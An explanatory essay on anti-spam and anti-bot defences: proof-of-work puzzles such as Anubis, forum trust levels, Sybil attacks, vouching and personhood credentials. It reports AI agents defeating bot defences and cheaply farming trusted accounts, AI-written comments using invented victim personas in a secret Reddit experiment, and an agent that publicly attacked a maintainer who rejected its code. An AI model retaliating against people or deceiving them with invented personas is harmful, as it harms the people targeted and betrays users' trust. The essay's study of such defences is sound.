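They estimated that a spammer's computer cost about $1 a day, including electricity and an internet connection. A spammer who also wanted to earn $1 a day from each machine had to take in $2. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per email, that meant sending 40,000 a day, so a puzzle of just over two seconds would have been enough to spoil the business. But spammers had once charged 0.1 cents, and advertisers could afford to pay that again, since a single mortgage lead was worth $50. At the higher price a spammer needs to send only 2,000 emails a day, and to prevent more than that each puzzle has to take

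86,400 seconds in a day ÷ 2,000 = 43 seconds

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so a limit of 2,000 a day was about 33 times the average. But spammers would buy fast machines. Even with puzzles designed to reduce the difference, the fastest computers were about four times as quick as the slowest, so the puzzle would have to be four times harder. That would cut the margin to about 8 times the average.

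Spammers could also hijack computers instead of paying for them. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million hijacked machines. To keep spam down to 1% of the 25 billion legitimate emails sent each day, the puzzle had to limit each machine to 250 emails a day. It would then take 346 seconds to solve, or nearly six minutes, which reduced the margin to about 4.

Those margins might have been enough if everyone sent an average amount of email. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider and found that 0.62% sent more than eight times the average in a day, and 1.56% more than four times. Many people switched on a computer, sent a batch of messages and switched it off, while a spammer's machine could solve puzzles all night. Measured by the hour, the scheme would therefore have obstructed 5% to 13% of legitimate senders.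 An easier puzzle would have obstructed fewer of them but let more spam through.

Back objected that the calculation ignored schemes that require proof of work only for a first message to a stranger. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, agreed that this might change the figures but thought it added many complications. Dwork later accepted that hijacked machines made proof of work unusable for email, according to an article on CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure.

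### Anubis and the crawlers

Crawlers looked like a better target for proof of work than email spammers. An email spammer sends perhaps a few hundred times as many messages as an ordinary person, but a crawler may fetch a million pages from a site where a reader opens ten. Many crawlers also only download a page's text and can't run the program that presents the puzzle, so even an easy puzzle stops them. And if a site's only problem is overload, the puzzle helps even if it only slows crawlers down.

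In January 2025 Xe Iaso, a software developer, released Anubis, a free program that stands in front of a website and gives suspicious visitors a Hashcash-style puzzle. People downloaded it almost 200,000 times within months, and its users included the GNOME desktop project, the video software project FFmpeg and UNESCO, according to 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*. By default, the visitor's browser has to find a hash with four leading zeros, and then it receives a pass that lasts a week.

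That pass weakens the economics, because a crawler can solve one puzzle and then fetch pages for seven days. In August 2025 the security researcher Tavis Ormandy worked out what this would cost. Ormandy, in *Anubis*, assumed that 11,508 sites used the program, one for each person who had starred it on GitHub. A free virtual machine could try about two million hashes a second, so it would take

11,508 × 65,536 ÷ 2,097,152 ≈ 360 seconds

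or six minutes, to earn a week's access to all of them.

Anubis nevertheless worked well at first. Slashdot reported that in March 2025 only 2,690 of 84,056 requests (3.2%) to GNOME's code-hosting site got past it. Some of the failed requests may have come from people who gave up waiting. Duke began using Anubis that June and noticed that its websites responded much faster.

Then the crawlers adapted. Ryabitsev-Prime, who helps to run kernel.org, the home of the Linux kernel's source code, reported in a post apparently from August 2026 that bots were solving puzzles with five leading zeros. Anubis and some analysis of suspicious requests together still stopped about 45% of all requests, but bots were using about a third of the servers' capacity. They were making roughly seven million requests a day, though that figure is a guess, because the bots closely resembled real browsers. GNOME has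 switched from Anubis to a commercial service run by Fastly, which carries web traffic, although GNOME said Anubis had given good results.

AI agents get past proof of work more easily than simple crawlers because they use real browsers, which solve the puzzle automatically. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues tested six agents between January and May 2026. The agents had to fill in a three-field form, much like leaving a comment, on websites with different defences. Some of them got past every defence, including Anubis, while the simple scrapers failed. But the researchers could tell all six agents from people by combining details of the network connection, the request and the browser.

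Iaso had expected to need such methods. In the program's documentation (*docs/design*), Iaso called the puzzle a "good enough" placeholder that would allow time to develop better ways of recognising automated browsers.

### What the puzzle costs people and agents

Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, made rough estimates of the time each puzzle takes.

| Leading zeros | Dedicated program | Browser calculation | Wait for a person, including page loading |
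|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 milliseconds | 130 milliseconds | 1–5 seconds |
| 5 | 20 milliseconds | 2 seconds | 5–15 seconds |

A dedicated program is therefore about 100 times as fast as a browser, a far bigger gap than the factor of four that troubled Laurie and Clayton. If people solve 10 million of these puzzles a day and lose two seconds on each, together they spend about 230 years waiting each year. Owners of old phones wait longest. The puzzle program runs in JavaScript, so people who have turned JavaScript off can't get in at all.

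In September 2026 Iaso announced an optional puzzle that needs a lot of memory as well as processing power. Computers differ less in memory speed than in processing speed, so the puzzle should remove much of the advantage of specialised solvers. In *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*, Iaso expects it to defeat programs that solve the old puzzles on graphics chips. The new puzzle relies on WebAssembly, a browser feature that some people disable. Iaso wrote in *I hate compilers* about not wanting to lock those people out.

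Better puzzles would still cost an agent's operator very little. If a processor costs 5 cents an hour to rent, a two-second puzzle costs about 0.003 cents. In the 2026 example from curl's bug reports, an AI scan cost about 9 cents per finding, more than 3,000 times as much. Writing a comment takes far less work than finding a security flaw, but even if the model calls for one comment cost only a tenth of a cent, the puzzle would add just 3%. The puzzle would have to run for 72 seconds to double the operator's cost per comment.

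Proof of work has more effect on the cheapest comment spam, which needs no model. The campaign in the earlier example earned 0.02 cents per attempt. With computer time at 5 cents an hour, a 15-second puzzle before every comment would use up all of that, and an honest visitor's browser could solve it while the visitor was typing. But this works only if the spammer's solver is no faster than a browser. If it were a hundred times faster, the visitor's browser would have to work for about 24 minutes to impose the same cost on the spammer, so a site would need a memory-heavy puzzle to narrow the gap. A spammer using hijacked computers would still pay nothing.

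*Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes puzzles that an agent's model has to solve, since the model is the expensive part of the agent. The puzzles are plain-text riddles that each take several steps of reasoning and general knowledge. With leading models, answering a riddle cost up to 9.2 times as much as creating it. The ratio is much larger for a hash puzzle, which takes tens of thousands of attempts to solve and one to check, but a cheap processor can make those attempts, while the riddles require model calls.

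The riddles are much too hard for a comment form. An agent solved a full set in two to five minutes, while people took 11 minutes and solved only part of it. The riddles make more sense on an interface that only programs use. A site could make them easy enough for an agent with one task, while a million requests would still take a lot of computation.

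## Reputation, votes and vouching

Computing power is cheap for an agent's operator, so some sites ask for something that takes longer to obtain. A reputation system gives an account more freedom as its record of good conduct grows. Spammers can still build up a trusted account, but they lose what they invested in it when the site bans it.

### Trust based on a record

The simplest reputation check requires one approved comment. Edublogs, a WordPress-based blog host for schools, explains in *Controlling Comments Using Discussion Settings* that new blogs by default hold a comment back unless the owner has approved an earlier one by the same author. A user complained on WordPress's bug tracker that this really approves an email address, since after one harmless comment, anything from the same address gets through. The reply was that owners who disliked the setting could choose to approve every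 comment.

Slashdot, a technology news site, had thousands of comments a day by 1999 and relied on its readers to sort them. Its founder, who writes as CmdrTaco, had started with about 25 hand-picked moderators and then added 400 people who had written good comments. Several dozen of the new moderators abused their power and lost it. After that, almost any regular reader could get a turn as a moderator, but with much less power, according to *Slashdot Moderation* (CmdrTaco, 1999).

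Slashdot's software picked moderators from logged-in readers who visited about as often as the average reader. It excluded the newest few thousand accounts and anyone with negative "karma", a running measure of how others had rated their comments. Each moderator got five points, and each point raised or lowered one comment's score by one on a scale from −1 to 5. Moderators couldn't rate comments in a discussion they had joined, and unused points expired after three days so that nobody could save them for a favourite argument. Readers chose the lowest score they wanted to see.

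Karma was easy to earn for someone who studied what moderators liked. TurnKey Linux's *An experiment* describes a user who wrote seven posts to a formula. Six reached the top score and the seventh got a 4, which raised the account's karma from neutral to excellent in 48 hours. After that, the account's posts started with a bonus point. This was one person's test, but it illustrates a general problem with karma, which measures whether readers liked an author's earlier posts and not what the author plans to do next.

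Wikipedia uses an account's age and number of edits to decide who may edit its most troubled pages. On the English edition, only accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits can change a "semi-protected" page. For some disputed subjects, the requirement is 30 days and 500 edits. These thresholds stop vandals who have just registered, but correcting a comma counts as much towards them as adding a well-researched paragraph.

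### Discourse's trust levels

Discourse, the forum program whose AI spam filter appeared earlier, has one of the most detailed schemes. Atwood (2018), in *Understanding Discourse Trust Levels*, describes it as a way to protect new users and their communities while newcomers learn how things work. These are the main default rules, which each forum can change:

| Level | What earns it | What it allows |
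|---|---|---|
| 0, New | Registering | Up to 10 replies and 3 new topics, with at most 2 links per post |
| 1, Basic | Opening 5 topics, and reading 30 posts over at least 10 minutes | Private messages, and flagging posts for moderators |
| 2, Member | Visiting on 15 days, reading 100 posts over at least an hour, replying in 3 topics, giving a like and receiving one | Inviting others to a discussion, and higher daily limits |
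| 3, Regular | In the last 100 days: visiting on 50, replying in 10 topics, giving 30 likes and receiving 20, and reading a quarter of new posts | Links without nofollow, and flags that can hide newcomers' posts |
| 4, Leader | Promotion by staff | Editing any post and closing topics |

On a forum that runs Discourse, a new member can post at once but can't send private messages to other members. The newcomer limits disappear after ten minutes of reading. The next level takes at least 15 days to reach. To become a Regular, a member has to visit every other day for over three months and write posts that other members like. The likes must come from at least five people on at least seven days, so one friend can't supply them all.

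Members keep levels 1 and 2 even if they stop visiting, though staff can still demote them. A Regular drops back to level 2 if their activity over the last 100 days falls below about 90% of the requirement. Members also can't hold level 3 if moderators have confirmed more than five spam or abuse flags against them, or if they were suspended in the last six months. The software won't demote a new Regular for the first 14 days.

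Discourse's *Default changes for trust level 3 requirements* announces a plan to extend those 14 days to 100 and to lower the cap on required reading in busy forums from 20,000 posts to 2,000. The changes are meant to help honest members of very active forums, who can't keep up with everything, but they also reduce the work for a patient spammer.

Spammers have reason to seek level 3, the rank of Regular. Search engines can count a Regular's links, and a Regular's spam flag immediately hides a post by a newcomer at level 0. Flags from several Regulars silence the newcomer and hide all their posts. These powers save moderators a lot of work, but someone who controlled a few Regular accounts could use them to silence honest newcomers.

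### One person with many accounts

Discourse's rule about likes assumes that five accounts belong to five people. If one operator runs seven accounts that like one another's posts over a couple of weeks, each can collect all the likes it needs. Atwood advises forum owners to watch for members who trade likes. A ring that only likes its own posts is fairly easy to spot, but its accounts can hide by liking strangers' posts as well.

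This is a Sybil attack, a term John Douceur of Microsoft Research introduced in 2002 in *The Sybil Attack*. The paper examines how a computer could check that two others are separate machines when it has contact with them only through messages. Without outside help, it can only set them a task that one machine could not do alone. But the task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with ρ times that machine's resources can pass as ρ different machines.

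The problem gets worse if the tests happen at different times, because the attacker can reuse the same resources for each one. A forum that requires a ten-second computation at registration lets one computer open 8,640 accounts a day. To prevent this, all members would have to solve their puzzles at the same moment, which no public website could arrange. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible in practice unless a trusted authority checks that each participant has only one identity.

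Later researchers found no easy way around this. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers that mentioned the problem. About half either proposed certified identities, as Douceur had, or described the problem without solving it.

### Cheap new names

A spammer using one account at a time can still defeat a reputation system by abandoning each account once it has a bad record and registering again. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, used game theory to work out how this harms everyone else.

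In their model, members of a large community meet in random pairs, round after round, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they earn one point each. A cheat who meets a cooperator earns two points, and the cooperator loses one. Two cheats earn nothing. If names are permanent, everybody can see who cheated last time and cheat them in return, so members do better by cooperating. But if new names are free, a member can cheat, gain the extra point and come back looking like a newcomer.

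The community can stop this by making it unpleasant to be new. Established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it until they have a record of their own. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues". Nobody gains by cheating and starting again if the dues cost at least as much as the cheating earned. When mistakes are rare, the average score per round is

average score = 1 − α ÷ (2 − α)

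where α is the share of members who leave and are replaced in each round. If everyone always cooperated, the average would be 1. With a turnover of 10%, it is about 0.95, and with 20% about 0.89. Communities with more newcomers therefore lose more. The average also hides how unequal the loss is, because an honest newcomer who meets a cheating veteran loses a point instead of gaining one, while the veteran makes a profit.

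Friedman and Resnick showed that the kinder policy of trusting newcomers until somebody misbehaves, and only then becoming suspicious of them, fails in a large community. Someone cheats or makes a mistake in almost every round, so newcomers are nearly always under suspicion. They also proved that no stable arrangement could do significantly better than dues. Newcomers are distrusted because people can change their names freely.

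The paper describes a real case from an online support group for parents of premature babies. A girl who said she was 15 deceived the group for months. Afterwards, members agreed to prove to a coordinator that they were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers. Discourse's restrictions on newcomers are much milder, but a new user with an urgent question and three useful links still has to leave one out.

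An entry fee could replace these dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich abuser would keep out many honest people with less money. Requiring a slow registration process instead wastes everyone's time.

Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person a single, permanent pseudonym for each community. An intermediary would check who was asking, make sure they hadn't asked before, and certify the pseudonym without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which transfers the signature to the letter. Members could then trust newcomers without knowing who they were, because a banned person couldn't return under another certified name. But somebody still has to verify that each applicant is a different person, which World ID and similar schemes now attempt to do.

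### When a record no longer takes human time

Earning trust on a forum mostly takes time. Suppose reaching trust level 2 on Discourse takes 90 minutes of work, including reading and three replies. If labor costs $2 an hour, each account costs a spammer $3. If moderators ban the account after five advertisements worth a cent each, the spammer has spent $3 to earn five cents.

An agent reduces the cost to about a cent. If a rented processor costs 5 cents an hour and can run ten browsers at once, 90 minutes in one browser costs 0.75 cents. Three replies at a tenth of a cent each add 0.3 cents. These figures are rough, but the account would still make a profit if the cost were several times higher.

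The agent can't speed up the 15 days of visits. But its operator can start 100 accounts every day, and after the first 15 days, 100 new members will be available each day. A minimum age delays the first attack but does little about later ones. It does give moderators time to notice, if they look, that many accounts share a network address or a writing style.

Approval from real people is harder to fake than visits and page views. To earn it, a spammer once had to write something people liked, which took skill as well as time. A secret experiment on Reddit in 2024 and 2025 suggested that a language model could also write things people like.

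### The University of Zurich experiment

People on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has 3.8 million members, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind, and the forum displays each member's total. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments in these debates. They read each comment before posting it, according to *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025).

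The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and some told invented personal stories. One claimed to be a male rape victim, another a domestic violence counsellor and a third a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* describes a separate program that searched people's profiles so that the replies could be tailored to them. The AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*.

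The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers and told the forum's members on 26 April 2025. They had helped more than a dozen research teams and didn't object to research in general. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that the moderators contrasted the experiment with an OpenAI study that had used an offline archive of the same forum. Nobody in the Zurich experiment had agreed to take part, and some people had discussed painful subjects with an invented victim or counsellor.

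Retraction Watch reported that the university at first stood by its approval of the study but had warned the lead researcher (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025), and its chief lawyer announced formal legal demands. The university then told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Researchers can't learn from an archive how people respond to an AI in a live argument, so the secrecy had a scientific purpose. But they could have tested persuasion on volunteers without inventing a rape victim.

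The persuasion result deserves some caution because it comes from an unpublished draft and people had checked the comments. Having to check comments would not deter a spammer, since checking 1,700 of them at a minute each would take about 28 hours and cost less than $60 at $2 an hour. A rate limit would not have helped much either, because the accounts together averaged about 14 comments a day, less than one each.

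### Digg

Digg was an early rival of Reddit that let readers vote stories up and down. In 2025 its founder, Kevin Rose, bought back the name with Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian. They promised a site focused on "humanity and connection" (Ortutay, 2025, *Fresh off his bid to acquire TikTok, Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian*). The new Digg had communities where members could post, comment and "digg" what they liked. It opened to everyone as a beta on 14 January 2026 (TechSpot, 2026).

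Spammers arrived within hours of Digg's relaunch. *Digg Relaunch Fails* (sdinfoserv, 2026) quotes a memo in which the chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that they had noticed Google still gave weight to Digg's links. Digg banned thousands of accounts and used internal and outside tools, but it could not keep up. In mid-March, after two months, it closed the beta and cut much of its staff. Mezzell admitted that Digg could no longer trust the votes and comments on its site, according to Engadget's *Digg shuts down for a 'hard reset'*.

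Fake votes are harder to filter than fake comments because a vote contains no text. They are also cheap. If an ordinary post gets 20 votes in its first hour, a spammer with 50 accounts can push any other post above it. At a tenth of a cent per CAPTCHA, registering all 50 accounts costs five cents, and the same accounts can vote again on the next post. If Digg cancels the votes a day later, the post has already been at the top.

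An established site can give more weight to votes from accounts with a long record, but a new one has few such accounts. Discourse handles this on new forums by starting the first 50 members at level 1. That is reasonable for a small, little-known forum, but Digg had a famous name and valuable links, so spammers were among the first to join.

Bots may not have been the only reason for the closure. According to the Daily Dot, Digg said in its X post about the layoffs that it hadn't found the right "product-market fit", which usually means that too few people wanted the product. More genuine members might have outvoted some of the spam, but the spam might also have driven members away. The evidence available outside the company isn't good enough to separate the two causes. Digg described the closure as a "hard reset" and announced that Rose would return full-time, so the company means to try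 again.

### Vouching

A community can also ask a known member to vouch for each new one. Discourse uses a mild form of this by starting people who join by invitation at level 1. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a stricter system for open-source software projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to.

Hashimoto reasoned that offering a change to a project once took enough effort to show some understanding of the code. AI tools had removed that effort, and the maintainers who run these projects were receiving large numbers of worthless changes. With Vouch, a project keeps a text file of approved people, and nobody else can contribute. According to Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, trusted members add a newcomer by writing a short comment on GitHub, and they can also "denounce" someone to block them. Each project decides who may vouch, what it takes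 to earn a vouch and what happens to people without one, according to the program's description on Ecosyste.ms.

Douceur's paper warns that if such a system lets any two accepted members admit a third, an attacker who gets two accounts accepted can use them to admit any number of others. The danger depends on whether newcomers can vouch in turn. If each can vouch for three more, one bad account can lead to 3 others, then 9 more, and a total of 363 after five rounds. A project can prevent this by letting only its maintainers vouch, but then it can grow only as fast as they get to know people.

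A project could instead record who vouched for whom and remove the right to vouch from anyone who admits a spammer. This would give members a good reason to be careful, but also a reason to refuse anyone they didn't know well, including most of the honest strangers.

Projects can also share vouch files, so that a person trusted by one is welcome in others, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. Good contributors then don't have to introduce themselves to each project. But a quarrel in one project could shut someone out of many, much as a mistaken report to Akismet affects every blog that uses it.

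One developer, rosslazer, has gone further and built an index that collects Vouch files from across GitHub and gives each person a score. In *Show HN*, rosslazer explains that a vouch counts for more if it comes from a project with many stars, GitHub's version of likes, and that the next step is to approve contributors automatically. That would bring back the Sybil problem, because anyone with enough accounts can make a project look popular by giving it stars, then use it to vouch for more accounts.

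Vouching is most likely to hurt people who know nobody in the project, including students, people who work alone, and users who have found one bug and want to send a correction. Many regular contributors must have started that way. A project can soften the effect by letting strangers introduce themselves in a discussion before they offer code, but an agent can write a friendly introduction too.

Vouching also governs only what happens inside the project. When the matplotlib project turned down an agent's code in February 2026, the agent published an attack on the maintainer who rejected it, and no list of approved contributors could have stopped that. But a vouched developer can use an agent to write code without causing much trouble, because the maintainers know whom to ask if the code is bad.

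There is little public evidence yet on whether Vouch works. A fall in worthless submissions would not be enough to show that it does, since a project that accepts nothing from strangers will get less junk from them. Maintainers would also need to count how many first-time contributors they accepted before and after adopting it, and how many of those stayed. These counts matter because a vouching rule can also block good submissions. The AI-assisted reports that curl received in 2026 were typically accurate, and such a rule would have turned away any that came from people its maintainers didn't know.

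## Proof that a person is behind an account

Vouching works only where members know each other. On a large site, a stranger could instead provide outside evidence that a person is behind the account. Such evidence can support three different claims, and site operators who confuse them may adopt a check that doesn't stop the abuse they are worried about.

### Three different claims

The weakest claim is that a human was present just now. CAPTCHAs were meant to show this, and passkeys now do it with less effort. A passkey is a secret key that a phone, computer or password manager stores in place of a password. To use it, the owner normally touches a sensor, looks at the camera or types a PIN. Reddit uses passkeys to check suspicious accounts but admits they prove only that "a human probably did something", according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs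 personhood verification methods*.

One person can pass a human-verification check for many accounts. If each check takes ten seconds, a worker paid $2 an hour can pass it for a thousand accounts in under three hours, for about $5.60.

A stronger claim is that the account belongs to one unique person. Votes and per-person limits depend on this, because otherwise one person could use many accounts, which is called a Sybil attack. The best-known service that tries to prove uniqueness is World ID, from Tools for Humanity. Its Orb device scans a person's iris to check that they haven't signed up before.

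A government ID supports a third claim, that the account belongs to a particular named person. Banks need to know this, but sites rarely need to know it about people who comment. A site can have another company check the document and pass on only some of the information. According to FIDO Alliance's *Reddit implements mandatory ID verification for UK users under Online Safety Act*, Reddit uses a company called Persona for age checks in the UK, and Persona keeps the images for up to seven days while Reddit keeps only the result and the date of birth.

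| Claim | Usual method | Can one person verify many accounts? | What the site learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human was present just now | Passkey, Face ID | Yes | Somebody probably approved the request |
| The account belongs to one unique person | World ID, personhood credential | Only up to a limit | The person is real and still within the limit |
| The account belongs to a named person | Government ID | Only if the site allows it, or with false or borrowed papers | A legal name, or whatever the checking company passes on |

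### How a personhood credential works

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed general rules for proving uniqueness without giving a name. A personhood credential certifies that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer, which could be a government, a company or a charity. The idea relies on the fact that AI in 2024 could neither pass as a person offline nor break strong cryptography.

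One version would work like this:

1. The applicant shows the issuer something that is hard to obtain twice, such as a passport, a tax number or an iris. The issuer checks that nobody has used it before. It can record that a passport number has been used without recording which credential it led to.
2. The applicant's phone creates a pair of matching keys. The private key stays on the phone, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid ones.
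3. When the person joins a site, the phone proves that it holds a private key matching one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a method of showing that a statement is true while revealing nothing else.
4. The phone also calculates a pseudonym for that site.

The pseudonym comes from a one-way function f, much like the hash function in Hashcash:

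pseudonym = f(private key, name of site)

The same key and site always give the same pseudonym, so the site can recognise a returning user. On another site the same key gives an unrelated pseudonym, and nobody can work out the key from either pseudonym. The proof in step 3 has to cover this calculation too, or the phone could make up a new pseudonym for every visit.

If the issuer's list holds a million keys, the site can identify its visitor only as one of a million people. Adler and colleagues require this privacy to hold even if the issuer and the sites compare their records. Friedman and Resnick wanted their certified pseudonyms to provide much the same privacy.

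World ID is the most prominent system of this kind, with six million sign-ups by July 2024. Adler and colleagues did not assess whether it meets their requirements, and they say their paper endorses no particular system. Some of them worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Tools for Humanity. In April 2026 Tools for Humanity announced that it was opening the code of World ID's protocol so that any app could use it, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). It has since released a toolkit for building zero-knowledge proofs into phone apps, according to McConvey's *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (2026).

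### Something scarce to count

Personhood credentials give a rate limit something scarcer to count than accounts or network addresses. The most accounts that a group of people can open is

accounts = people × issuers × accounts per credential

Adler and colleagues want several issuers of credentials, so that nobody depends on a single one. If a site accepts credentials from four issuers and allows three accounts per credential, each person can open 12 accounts. A spammer who wants a thousand accounts then needs the credentials of 84 people, whereas getting a thousand picture CAPTCHAs solved costs $1.

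Bans also become harder to escape. Someone who returns with the same credential has the same pseudonym, so the site can refuse them without knowing who they are. A spammer can get only a few credentials, and each ban leaves them with one fewer to use on that site.

But the ban applies only to that site. The same credential produces a new pseudonym everywhere else, and the privacy rules stop sites from matching them. If each advertisement earned a cent, a spammer who posted five on each of 10,000 blogs could make $500 from one credential, even if every blog then banned it. Credentials therefore protect a single large site, where a spammer needs many accounts at once, better than they protect thousands of small ones. The blogs would still need a service like Akismet to pool reports about the links.

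Lost phones are also a problem, because an issuer that keeps no record of who holds which key can't cancel the key on a missing phone. If it hands out a replacement, a banned spammer can get a new key by claiming to have lost a phone too. Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials could expire after a short time, so that the owner of a lost phone only has to wait for the next renewal. But if renewal creates a new key, it also creates new pseudonyms. If credentials last a year, a banned spammer could return under a new pseudonym within a year.

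### Selling and lending

A credential can't prove that the person using it is the one who enrolled. Adler and colleagues expect that if sites don't limit its use, "authentication farms" will appear, where people verify accounts and hand them over to AI. Paid CAPTCHA solving works the same way, except that a person can sell thousands of CAPTCHA answers a day but has only a few credentials to sell.

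Scarcity should raise the price of a credential, but perhaps not by enough to deter buyers. At the 19 cents an hour a CAPTCHA worker earned in 2010, selling a credential for $5 would bring in as much as about 26 hours of work. The seller would lose access to some sites, but that matters little to someone who never uses them.

The issuer can make renting harder by regularly checking that the original holder still has the credential. A holder who rents it out then has to be available for each check, but could agree to look at a phone once a month for a fee. Frequent checks also annoy honest holders and are hard to do without weakening privacy. Adler and colleagues argue only that credentials reduce the scale of deception. Someone can still hand a single verified dating profile to an AI agent and run a romance scam, but can't easily run hundreds.

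### People without credentials

About 850 million people have no official identification, and refugees often struggle to get or keep papers. Older people may have trouble with the technology. A credential based on irises or fingerprints could reach many people who have no passport. But its accuracy can differ between demographic groups, and many privacy and civil liberties organisations object to collecting any biometric data.

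Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials are less likely to exclude people if sites require them only for extra features. A forum could let anyone post under the limits it sets for newcomers and ask for a credential only from those who want to vote.

Even a voluntary credential can become hard to refuse. Adler and colleagues argue that people with nothing to hide will choose to verify their AI agents, so sites will start to distrust agents whose owners don't. The same reasoning applies to human commenters. Readers may mistake a refugee without papers, or someone who doesn't want an iris scan, for a bot because they lack a credential. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that readers might discount what unverified people write.

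### The power of issuers and sites

An issuer can refuse applicants, choose which sites to serve, or create false credentials for its own use. The system's privacy helps hide false credentials, because a false key looks like any other key on the list. A hostile government could also deny credentials to dissidents, whose posts would then look less credible.

If there are several issuers, a person refused by one can apply to another. False credentials remain a problem, because a site that accepts several issuers is exposed to the least honest of them. Adler and colleagues also propose outside audits and open code. They note that some issuers have a cryptocurrency attached, which complicates their financial relationship with the people they enrol. Several governments restricted World ID's project, then called Worldcoin, over its data collection, though some later lifted their restrictions.

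Credentials also give sites more power, because a site's mistakes become harder to escape. Today, someone banned by mistake can usually open another account. If the ban applies to the credential, that person loses all access to the site, so a site that bans credentials needs a proper appeals process.

### Anonymity

The pseudonym hides the holder's name, but a site can still recognise a browser by its fingerprint, and a careless comment can reveal who wrote it. A dishonest site could also trick people into uploading a passport photo, supposedly to renew their credential. Even a sound system could discourage people from speaking freely if they don't trust it to protect their privacy, and few have the expertise to check the cryptography.

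The strength of this objection depends on what the site would otherwise require. A credential reveals far less than a passport, so it is an improvement for sites that would have demanded a passport. But it would be a new hurdle on a blog that has never asked its commenters for anything.

### Reddit's name tags for bots

Reddit chose a lighter check. On 25 March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a policy under the title "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) gives the fullest account of its four parts.

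The first is an [App] label, which Reddit began adding on 31 March to the profiles of accounts that use automation in allowed ways. Bots built on Reddit's developer platform get a slightly different label, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Developers can register their bots, and Reddit also notifies accounts it has identified as automated. It encourages people to use separate accounts for their programs and themselves. Otherwise, a moderator who runs a script for routine chores could get the label even if they type every comment by hand.

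Reddit also continues to remove an average of about 100,000 harmful bots and spam accounts a day. PPC Land corrected its article to clarify that this is a long-standing rate, not a new crackdown. The number doesn't show how many bots Reddit misses. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), a critical article on a small technology site, reports that one shop was selling new Reddit accounts for 9.3 cents each in November. At that price, spammers could replace a day's removed accounts for about $9,300.

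Reddit asks for proof that a person is behind an account only when the account looks suspicious, such as when it posts too fast. It may restrict accounts that fail. Reddit CEO Steve Huffman expected these checks to be rare, and the company started with Face ID and passkeys, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit was also considering World ID. It called government ID services "the least secure, least private, and least preferred" choice and planned to use them only where the law requires it.

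The last part of Reddit's plan makes it easier to report suspected bots. Reddit also plans to consider informal remarks, such as replies accusing someone of being a bot. Some users feared that opponents could use this to trigger checks on people with unpopular views. Others worried about false positives. One had lost her Instagram account after its system wrongly flagged her as a bot, and she had not got it back despite sending in videos of herself.

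Reddit allows people to write with AI, though individual communities can set stricter rules. Huffman, Reddit's CEO, called AI writing "annoying" but said it will be part of how people communicate. In an interview quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*, he said the question was whether a human was using Reddit at that moment, whatever tools they used.

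There is little public evidence yet on how well these human checks work. Reddit announced results in July, but they were for its filters. According to PCWPlus' Hungarian report *A Reddit mesterséges intelligenciával veszi fel a harcot… a mesterséges intelligencia ellen* (2026), Reddit said that new systems built on language models prevented an average of 23 million views of spam a day. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) explains that part of the problem was hidden marketing by brands that wanted chatbots to mention them. A passkey check wouldn't stop an employee from posting such marketing, because the employee is human.

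### A real person, but perhaps not the author

A personhood credential shows that a real person enrolled, but not that the person wrote a given post, agrees with it or has even read it.

Novaknown argues that the accounts in the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit would have passed Reddit's check, because a researcher was behind each one and Reddit allows AI-assisted writing. Reddit might never have checked them, since each account posted less than once a day on average.

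A limit of one account per person would have had more effect, because a small research team could not have run dozens of accounts. The team could still have posted all of its roughly 14 AI-written comments a day from a single account, but its invented characters would then have shared one posting history, and readers who checked it might have noticed.

World's AgentKit tools now let someone with a World ID openly delegate it to an AI agent, which can then prove that a unique human is behind it, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that supported agents include the coding programs Claude Code and Codex. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October World also launched tools for banks that include agent verification.

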